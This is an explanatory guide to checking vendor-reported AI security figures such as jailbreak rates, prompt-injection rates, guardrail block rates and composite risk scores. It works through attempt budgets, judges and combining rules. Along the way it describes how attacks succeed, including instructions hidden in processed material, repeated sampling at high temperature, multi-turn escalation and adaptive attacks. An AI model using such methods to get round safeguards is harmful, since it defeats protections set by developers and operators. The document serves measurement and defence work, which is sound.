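# Validating vendor-reported AI security metrics: jailbreak rates, leakage scores, risk reduction and compliance scores

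## What the reported numbers are and what it means to validate them

Companies that sell AI models, or products to protect them, advertise security with numbers. Most of the attacks used to produce these numbers are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, typed by a user or hidden in a document or web page, that makes an AI system drop the task its operator gave it. These vendors run collections of such attacks against their own products and publish the results as a percentage, score or grade. Buyers use the figure to pick a model or satisfy an auditor, usually without having seen the test.

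The security company Lakera sells a guardrail, a filter around a model that blocks harmful requests, answers or actions. Its product page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, lists a "97.7% PINT Score" and a false-positive rate of 0.16% for the guardrail, without a date, product version or test description beside either number. PINT is Lakera's own Prompt Injection Test. Lakera said at release that the first version contained 3,007 English inputs: attacks from public datasets and the company's private database, harmless inputs that look like attacks, ordinary chat messages and public documents. Lakera publishes the evaluation code but keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train on them, and says it never trains its own guardrail directly on them either.

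Those precautions are sensible, but a reader of the product page cannot tell how many of the inputs were attacks, whether 97.7% is the share of attacks caught or the share of all inputs classified correctly, which version of the test produced it, or whether anyone reworded the failed attacks and tried again. The 0.16% false alarm rate is also hard to interpret. If it came from the same 3,007 inputs, it represents at most four false alarms.

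### Five kinds of figure

The *attack success rate*, or jailbreak rate, is the share of attacks that a test counts as successful, but tests differ in what they count as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates usually count attack goals. A goal is one harmful outcome, such as a guide to building a phishing website, and a tester may try many prompts for each goal before recording a failure, which raises the rate. Other rates count single tests. In Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard*, a jailbreak score of 18% means that 18% of the jailbreak tests breached the model. In late 2026 the testing startup Gray Swan published rates for indirect prompt injection that ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems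 less often* explains the 94.3% only as the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could refer to either goals or single tests.

A guardrail's *block rate* or *detection rate*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful content that it stops or flags. AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content, which is the best case, not the expected one. A block rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, because a filter that blocks everything has a block rate of 100%.

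Many vendors quote accuracy instead, meaning the share of all inputs, harmful and harmless together, that the filter sorts correctly. If one input in ten is an attack, a filter that never blocks anything is 90% accurate. Others quote precision (the share of flagged inputs that really were attacks) and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate). Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, reports that the security company Alice tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts and that its own came first, with a precision of 0.890 and an F1 of 0.857. From those two numbers a buyer can work out the one that probably matters more:

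true-positive rate = (F1 × precision) / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.763 / 0.923 ≈ 0.83

So Alice's detector missed about one attack in six on Alice's own test.

A *leakage score* measures how often, or how much, protected data appears in a system's output. Vendors differ on what counts as protected. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes an indicator for leaks of personal information, whether the model memorised it in training or a tester extracted it in conversation, and each leak gets a severity tag. Superagent also counts API keys, secrets and database records. Hidden system instructions could count too, and a model might leak them readily but never reveal a customer's address.

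A *percentage risk reduction* compares the failure rate before and after a control is added. If p₀ is the rate before and p₁ the rate after, the absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀. VentureBeat cited figures from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By the 200th attempt against a system that operates a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The absolute reduction is 21.5 points and the relative reduction is 27%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number, even though attackers who made 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time with safeguards in place.

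The *compliance-alignment score*, the most loosely defined of the five, is meant to show how far a system meets a law, standard or framework. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index with four dimensions, which the organisation derived from the EU AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and its own evaluation protocols. EuroSafeAI scores each dimension from 0 to 100 and chose to weight all four equally when combining them into a grade.

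### How vendors build one score out of many

Any of these figures can disappear into a composite. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools, started with the simplest recipe: its risk score is the average of four categories, namely jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity. In 2024 MediaPost printed the parts for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which were 0.00% for jailbreaks, 38.27% for bias, 21.78% for malware and 0.86% for toxicity. They average to 15.23%, exactly the published score. Nearly all of it comes from bias and malware, so a buyer who took 15.23% for a jailbreak rate would be badly wrong. (The perfect zero raises a question of its own, about which jailbreaks Enkrypt AI tried.)

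On a newer leaderboard, Enkrypt AI tests models for bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and combines the same five results in two ways. Its "NIST Risk Score", named after the US standards agency, is a plain average. Its "OWASP Score" is an average weighted using a ranking of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Bias has a weight of 17, insecure code 18 and the other three 10 each. Suppose attacks on two models succeed 10% of the time on every test, except that they succeed 50% of the time on bias for the first model and 60% of the time on toxicity for the second. The first model looks safer on the NIST score (18 against 20), but the second looks safer on the OWASP score (17.7 against 20.5). Enkrypt AI also converts the NIST score into a rating out of five, using a formula equivalent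 to 5 − 0.08 × score. A model on which a quarter of attacks succeed on average gets a respectable-looking 3.

Lakera's AI Model Risk Index runs from 0, for a model that resisted every attack, to 100, for one that failed every time. The company describes the overall score as a weighted average of five attack categories. Equal weights reproduce the totals in Lakera's *Meta Llama 4 Maverick Risk Report* and *Meta Llama 4 Scout Risk Report* to two decimal places, but buyers could reasonably choose other weights. The last row below shows the result for a buyer who cares most about keeping a service running and gives denial of service 40% of the total and each of the other categories 15%.

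| Attack category | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting hidden instructions or data | 84.4 | 55.7 |
| Overriding instructions directly | 100 | 85.0 |
| Adding unwanted content through processed material | 100 | 100 |
| Overriding instructions through processed material | 100 | 100 |
| Causing refusal of legitimate work (denial of service) | 75.0 | 100 |
| Lakera's overall score | 91.88 | 88.14 |
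| Overall score with denial of service at 40% | 87.7 | 91.1 |

Scout is the safer model by Lakera's total but the riskier one by the buyer's. The category labels also need checking. The reports expand DCE, the first category, as "Direct Context Extraction", but Lakera's post introducing the index expands it as "Direct Constraint Evasion", which sounds like a different attack.

RiskRubric mixes more kinds of evidence than either of these. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, created it with the companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma (*RiskRubric Overview*, Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes testing each model with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts, and reviewing its documentation. Each model gets a report card with a grade from A to F, based on six pillars. One is security, which covers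 prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code. Another is transparency, which covers things like licence terms and published data sources.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance changed the pillars and weights in its RiskRubric score. It cut the weight of security from 25% to 20%, removed the "Reputation" pillar, and added one for "Excessive Agency", meaning a system that oversteps its assigned scope, at 16% (Catteddu, 2026, *RiskRubric Updates*). If the score is a weighted average of the pillars, a model with 40 for security and 90 for everything else rises from 77.5 to 80 without any change to the model. *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes the revised method's target as residual risk, the risk left once controls are in place, rather than attack resistance alone, and calculates it from impact and likelihood as well as attack success rates.

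### Four choices behind every figure

Chouldechova and colleagues take an attack success rate apart into the criterion for success, the goals, the conditions of the attack and the step that aggregates the results. With small changes of name the same division fits the other figures too. Somebody chose a test set, a system configuration, a judge and a combining rule. For the simplest rate, with one attempt at each of n requests, all four fit on one line:

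attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a request from the test set, L is the system, φ is its configuration, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The combining rule is to add up the verdicts and divide by n.

The test set limits what the figure can measure. PINT's first version was entirely in English, so a score on it is of little use to a company with Portuguese-speaking customers.

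Configuration can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no added safeguards. Against the same model in the graphical-interface system, with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The networking company Cisco tests models without added guardrails for its security leaderboard, to give every model the same baseline. However, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley acknowledge in the leaderboard's announcement that some cloud providers enforce filters that nobody can switch off, so a few of the scores may partly reflect the provider's filters. Customers set the filter thresholds in Amazon's product, and a block rate measured at one setting may not hold at another.

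The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. Lakera counts any forced departure from the assigned role as a failure, so getting a bank's support chatbot to write a haiku about chemistry scores the same as getting it to give instructions for making an explosive. Its reasoning, which is defensible, is that an attacker who can override the rules for one can override them for the other. A buyer who worries only about dangerous content would not count the haiku as a failure, and would get a lower failure rate from the same transcripts. Judges also make mistakes in applying whatever standard they use.

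Cisco's combined score gives equal weight to attacks made in a single message and attacks spread over a conversation. A model that resists 95% of the first kind and 45% of the second therefore scores 70, which Cisco labels "Good", the same as a model that resists 70% of both.

### Three meanings of "validate"

A vendor that calls its figure validated may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

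The least demanding form of validation is recomputation, which means reproducing the number from the vendor's records. The averages above are shallow recomputations because they start from category scores that the vendors had already calculated. Shallow checks can still find errors. Lakera's Maverick report ranks the model 19th in its summary and 14th out of 14 in its analysis, perhaps because the company added models to the index and updated only one of the two sections. A deeper recomputation starts from the log of every attempt, response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems in published rates are often impossible to correct unless the testers kept very detailed logs, and they ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were inadequate. RiskRubric now requires the organisations that run its tests to keep the raw material for audit.

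Reproduction also requires somebody to run the test again and compare the results. This depends on the test's *reliability*, meaning how consistently it gives the same answer when repeated. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so small differences between runs are normal. A test that gives a model 12% on Monday and 13% on Thursday is reliable enough for most purposes, but one that jumps to 30% with nothing changed is not. Catteddu lists stable scores across repeat runs, "within reasonable bounds", among the conditions for running RiskRubric tests. An outsider trying to reproduce Lakera's 97.7% has the code but would need the company's permission to use the inputs.

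Most buyers have the last meaning in mind, that the figure measures security where they intend to use the product. This is a question of *validity*, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a lack of validity with a deliberately silly test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could recompute the result from the logs, and repeat runs might agree closely, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. A larger sample would reduce the random error without bringing the result closer to the target quantity, the true rate it is meant to estimate.

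Vendors themselves are fairly candid about the limits of these numbers. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera warns that 99% accuracy on a public prompt-injection dataset does not make an effective defence. Cisco states in a disclaimer on its leaderboard that it does not guarantee that any model is safe or fit for a particular use. Snyk, which sells a competing risk score, calls a score that ignores how the customer deploys the model "a guess". Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* is the harshest. It puts the usual vendor claim at 95–98% accuracy or more and says that Mindgard has yet to meet a guardrail it could not bypass with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the defence. Mindgard sells security testing and so has an incentive to say this, but it is right that a 97% detection rate on a vendor's preferred benchmark is a different claim from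 the same rate in production against attackers who adapt.

A buyer can sometimes go straight to this last check. Nobody outside Lakera can recompute the 97.7% without the private inputs, but any customer with trial access could run the guardrail on attacks written for its own chatbot, with its own documents and permissions, and Lakera's published code accepts other datasets. The result would be a separate estimate of a quantity closer to the one the customer needs, not a confirmation of the advertised number. The quantity a customer needs does not have to be a percentage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

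## Working out what a reported jailbreak rate claims

In July 2026 OpenAI published results from GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injection weaknesses in its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. These rates are not directly comparable, so dividing one by the other does not show that the newer model is about 1,700 times harder to attack. The 84% is a share of scenarios, and GPT-Red can revise its prompt and try again, while the 0.05% is a share of single attempts. The attacks also differed, because GPT-Red hid its instructions in material that GPT-5.1 processed but gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol directly.

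OpenAI may well have made its models much safer. One attack method, Fake Chain-of-Thought, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison at least uses the same attack on both models, whereas the ratio of 1,700 is meaningless.

### The target quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues use an example from medicine to explain what goes wrong in such comparisons. Suppose 65% of the patients given a new treatment in a trial are alive after three years, against 40% of those given the standard treatment. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment goes beyond this result by assuming that future patients will also do better on it. Anyone who calls the treatment superior also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, although it leaves out side effects and cost. Buyers likewise infer from a jailbreak rate measured in one test how the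 product will do against attacks that nobody has run yet, and they assume that the rate is a fair indicator of security.

For jailbreaks, the paper defines the target quantity using three things:

- a success criterion, s, which settles exactly which responses to a request count as harmful;
- a distribution of goals, D, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent, including how common each kind is;
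- the conditions of attack, such as what the attacker knows about the system and whether the attacker developed the attacks on that system or on a different one.

A rule for combining the outcomes completes the definition. With one attempt per goal, the target quantity is

α = P(s(L(P); P) = 1), with P drawn at random from D

α is the chance that the system L produces an actually harmful response to a request drawn at random from the population D. Nobody can observe α directly, so a tester has to substitute a finite list of requests for D and a judge for s. The published attack success rate is calculated from these substitutes.

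A reader can safely compare two rates if their target quantities match, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own target quantity. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails the first condition, however many patients took part. The second condition can fail if a judge makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's, because the measured rates can then differ even when the true rates are equal.

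Running the same test on both systems does not guarantee either condition. If a developer has since trained its model on the benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures what it did. Two different tests can also measure the same thing. For example, anyone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but separate procedures for English and French.

Some published comparisons fail the first condition. VentureBeat set Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 beside OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 31.5% in a web browser without safeguards. OpenAI reported a robustness score, where higher is better, on attacks it already knew about that targeted the model's connections to other services. The two companies measured different attacks in different settings, so subtracting the robustness score from 100 to get an attack success rate would not make the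 results comparable.

The same problem arises within a single report when a vendor compares categories of harm. A model with a higher jailbreak rate for adult content than for crime may be weaker on adult content, or the tester may have written easier requests for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's exam in one subject and a graduate's exam in another. Comparing the categories would make sense if the requests in each matched those that real users send.

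### How the combining rule changes the rate

A made-up test with four harmful requests and three attacks shows how much depends on the combining rule.

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | failure | failure |
| 2 | success | failure | failure |
| 3 | failure | success | failure |
| 4 | failure | failure | failure |

Three of the twelve attempts succeeded, so the share of attempts is 25%. At least one attack worked on three of the four requests, so the share of goals is 75%. The best single attack, A, worked on half of the requests, so a tester interested in reusable attacks could report 50%. Researchers do not agree on names for these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" refers to the 75% kind of rate in Chu and colleagues' 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, but to the 50% kind in the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer method.

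Adding a fourth attack could raise the 75% or the 50% but could never lower them, so a tester who tries more attacks will tend to report higher rates for the same system. The 50% might also overstate how well A would do on new requests, because the tester picked A as the best attack after seeing these results.

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a stricter rule. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as a "universal jailbreak" only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each model and found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its headline, the press release says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true by FAR.AI's rule, but an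 attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not have counted. The made-up system in the table would also have no universal jailbreaks by this rule.

The rule suits FAR.AI's purpose because a reusable attack is more useful to a criminal than one that works once by luck. A buyer worried about a single dangerous answer needs a different figure.

### The effect of repeated attempts

The number of attempts has the largest effect on rates that count goals. Suppose that each attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

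chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, an attacker who tries once succeeds 1% of the time. With 90 tries the chance is about 60%, and with 392 it is about 98%. The system has not changed at all. (The formula assumes that the system's responses vary from one try to the next. If the settings make it respond identically every time, repeating the same prompt achieves nothing.)

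The 392 comes from a real comparison in *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation* (2023). Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined how the two rates were calculated. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged that. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they judged a single response per request. They were therefore comparing what is in effect a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate.

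Huang and colleagues gave the new method 392 tries at each request and the older method only one. A request that works one time in a hundred would therefore nearly always count as a success for the new method and a failure for the older one. The new method may still be better, but we cannot tell from these numbers. The comparison would have been fairer if the older method had also been given 392 tries. It had produced 500 candidate attacks for each request, and Huang and colleagues used only the last.

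Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version on the 7B and 13B chat models, using the same 100 requests. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

The best-of-49 rate can rise while the single-try rate stays the same, because it also depends on how success is spread across requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, both rates are 20%, because repetition never helps. If all 100 requests succeed a fifth of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. Raising the temperature moved the Llama models some way from the first situation towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more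 of them had at least a small chance.

This makes plain repetition a surprisingly strong attack. The researchers took 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 88%, give or take 4 points, for the best of their 17 jailbreak methods on that model, with a similar number of tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were not really harmful, so the gap between 83% and 88% does not measure how much the best jailbreak adds. Still, a best-of-50 rate is evidence of a clever attack only if it beats the rate from sending the plain request 50 times. For a buyer, a low single-try rate does not rule out a high success rate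 for an attacker who keeps resending the same request.

### Reading a developer's attempt curve

Some developers publish rates for several attempt budgets, which is much more useful than publishing one number. Anthropic did this in November 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on how it tested the model. The rates come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks on models that use tools. Gray Swan collected the attacks in a public arena and kept ones that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

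The formula for independent attempts gives much higher numbers, as the third column below shows.

| Attempts | Reported rate | If every goal were equally hard | If 37% of goals were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The most likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Attackers achieve the easy ones in the first few tries, so their later attempts are on the harder ones. The last column is a deliberately crude illustration, which assumes that attempts succeed about 7.5% of the time on 63% of the goals and never on the rest. It fits the reported curve almost exactly.

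The same reasoning holds for any mixture of goals. If attempts are independent, the true rate after K attempts cannot exceed the rate that the formula gives for the average p. This limit does not apply to adaptive attackers, who learn from their failures and may do better on the fiftieth try than on the first.

The 37% of goals that seem out of reach may not be. If attempts on those goals succeeded one time in 10,000 instead of never, the rate after 100 attempts would be hardly different, at 63.3%, but after 10,000 attempts it would be about 86%. We can't tell from a curve that stops at 100 attempts which is the case, and an automated attacker may be able to make 10,000.

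Readers also need to check which test a curve belongs to. The same system card reports a separate test of prompt injection in coding, for which Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan. With extended thinking, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. Quoting the 63% as a coding result would greatly overstate the model's vulnerability to prompt injection in coding, and quoting the 10.0% for tool use in general would understate its vulnerability there.

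Anthropic has since retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models were scoring too close to the maximum to be distinguished. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced it with another Gray Swan benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The new benchmark measures how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of tries.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
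|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The reported rates are again lower than the formula predicts, although for Opus 5 much of the gap could come from rounding in the 0.2% figure. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% is about 60 times the 0.05% that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's attempts on the same model. Both rates are for single attempts, so the difference must come from the attacks, the scenarios or the way each company set up and scored its test.

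The test conditions were not quite the same across the rows. Gray Swan's benchmark tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the others, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had been attacking that model.

Even so, some comparisons hold despite a mismatch. Anthropic points out that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Extra attempts can only help the attacker, so allowing the same number against both models would widen the gap. Any hidden safeguards on OpenAI's side would favor GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison. The ranking on this set of attacks therefore holds despite both mismatches, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

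The card's most useful tables give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken. In coding, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. The figure was 0.54% when the model operated a graphical interface. Despite these similar rates, Shade, which made 200 attempts at each scenario, broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 graphical ones. The percentages imply about 45 successes across the 13 coding scenarios and 15 in the single graphical one. If every scenario had been equally hard, Shade would have broken about two thirds of them in both tests.

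The two ways of counting can point to opposite conclusions about whether a safeguard helps. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on the coding scenarios with and without probes, which inspect the material that tools return before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance. A vendor could still present the probes as an improvement or a setback by publishing only one of the two measures.

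### Writing the claim out in full

A reader can turn a headline rate into a claim that somebody could check by filling in the italics below.

> An attacker made *this many attempts* at each of *these goals* against *this version of the system*, with *these settings and safeguards*. *This judge* decided which attempts succeeded. The figure is *the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of goals with at least one success, or the result of another rule*.

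The first blank should describe the whole system tested, not just name the model. Anthropic tested prompt injection on Claude Fable 5.1 under the conditions users of its products would encounter, including a filter that can block a request and have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. A rate from those tests describes both models and the filter together. A customer who runs Fable 5.1 without the filter would be using a different system.

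Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 is one of the few published results that fill every blank:

Professional testers' prompt injections targeted Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Cowork with extended thinking and no safeguards. The test allowed 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments that had not been used to train the model, and a program in each environment checked whether an attack had worked. Attacks succeeded on 3.70% of attempts, and at least once in 11 of the 129 environments.

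The claim's main limit is that the 3.70% describes a configuration no Claude Cowork customer uses, because the product never runs without safeguards. With the product's strongest safeguards on, none of the attacks succeeded.

In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% for the model alone, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic calculated this rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attacks the model encountered, so it is not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts gets in at least once. With independent attempts, the share of environments with at least one success could be as low as 1.4%, if every attempt worked in a few environments and none worked elsewhere, or as high as about 76%, if every attempt everywhere had the same chance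 of working. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether attacks succeeded. Anthropic expected it to count some failures as successes but to miss almost no real successes.

News reports often omit the conditions entirely, as one did with Gray Swan's prompt injection rates of late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* says Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were compromised 2.3% and 2.5% of the time "within 15 attacks", so 15 is the attempt budget. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same two numbers as attack success rates, without the attempt budget.

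The omission matters most for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has a rate of 94.3%. If the attempts were independent and every goal equally hard, a single-attempt rate of about 17% would produce 94.3% within 15 attempts. A reader who isn't told the attempt budget would assume that nearly every attack on the model works. A 17% single-attempt rate is still poor, but a vendor could describe the same model with either number.

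A buyer cannot tell which model did better from Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July. Gray Swan supplied both benchmarks and both tests allowed 15 attempts, but iAfrica's article leaves out the scenarios, the safeguards and the judge, all of which the buyer would need from Gray Swan.

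## Checking which attacks and requests were tested

A vendor can state every detail of a claim honestly and still publish a misleading rate if the test set contains the wrong requests or attacks. A buyer who can get the test set, or even a sample of it, should read it before checking the arithmetic.

### Are the harmful requests harmful?

For their jailbreak comparison, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that companies such as OpenAI and Google forbid in their policies. When they sent the requests without any jailbreak, the requests still "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B, another open model, although a model with reasonable safety training ought to refuse nearly all of them. In a few categories, including adult content, rates reached 80% to 94%.

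Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why. One request in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. They then compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy, which bans campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups, among other things. For one request, an answer would clearly have broken the policy. Seven others were borderline and two were harmless.

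Much of the trouble comes from how the requests are worded. Eight of the ten begin with "Can you" or "Could you", and most give no details of the campaign. When asked whether it could help produce social media posts for a campaign, Llama 3 replied with a request for more information. It refused the one request that clearly broke the policy, which was about targeting undecided voters. Chu and colleagues nevertheless highlighted political activities as the category with the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. A stricter reader could count some of the borderline requests as violations, since the policy also bans "facilitating" forbidden activities, but most of the requests in the category would still be open to dispute.

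Harmless requests distort a jailbreak rate in a predictable way. Suppose that a share h of the requests is harmless, that the system answers all of those, and that the judge counts every answer as a success. Then

measured rate = (1 − h) × true rate + h

With h at 20% and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate is 24%. If the vendor cuts the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 20.8%. A model that still has a true rate of 5% but also refuses the harmless requests would score 4%. It would look six times as secure as the first model, although it is equally secure and less helpful.

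A simple precaution is to publish the rate for plain requests next to the rate under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports both for 264 requests sent to eight models with downloadable weights, first unchanged and then rewritten using eleven jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Someone who saw only the second number might attribute all of it to jailbreaks, although the plain requests alone produced a rate more than half as high. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they refuse any request written in the style of a jailbreak.

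Tests of guardrails have a related problem, because datasets define "malicious" differently. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) combines several public datasets, including one where the label marks harmful instructions and two where it marks prompt injections. Seven models answered all 6,000 prompts, about half of which were labeled malicious, and a judge found only 3.66% of the 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and answer harmful. Even if every harmful pair began with a malicious prompt, more than 90% of the pairs with malicious prompts were not judged harmful. A guardrail that blocks 95% of malicious prompts therefore prevents far fewer harmful answers than the number of prompts it blocks, because the models would have handled most of those prompts safely without it.

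### Does the test set cover the threat?

Many well-known benchmarks send a model one message and judge one answer (a single-turn test), but real attackers can continue the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report Cisco published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models (those available only through their developers' services). Each model received the same 2,006 single messages. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt between messages, such as by rephrasing a refused request, taking on a persona or escalating gradually. That test comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. As on Cisco's leaderboard, the models ran without added guardrails.

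The table gives the attack success rates for eight of the 15 models, in order of their single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
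| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of Grok have single-turn rates only a tenth of a point apart, but of the 15 models tested, Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate and that version of Grok has the highest. Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate is the fourth-highest. Single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points for eight models, and for three of those, all from Amazon, the multi-turn rate is lower. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model's multi-turn rate will be at least as high as its single-turn rate.

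The change in ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any model's rise or fall. Cisco used the same test procedure and prompt collections for every model, so comparisons within each column are fair. Comparisons across a row are weaker. GPT-5.4's rate is nine times as high in the multi-turn test, but the two tests used different prompt collections, and one counted messages while the other counted attacks within conversations. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies.

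The order at the top of the multi-turn ranking is uncertain too. With an average of about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error is roughly 2.4 points for Nova 2 Lite and 2.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, so chance could explain the 3.3-point difference between them, but not the 80-point difference between Nova 2 Lite and Grok. A multi-turn rate also needs a description of its test settings, because *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the judge or the number of turns and retries substantially changes how multi-turn attack methods rank.

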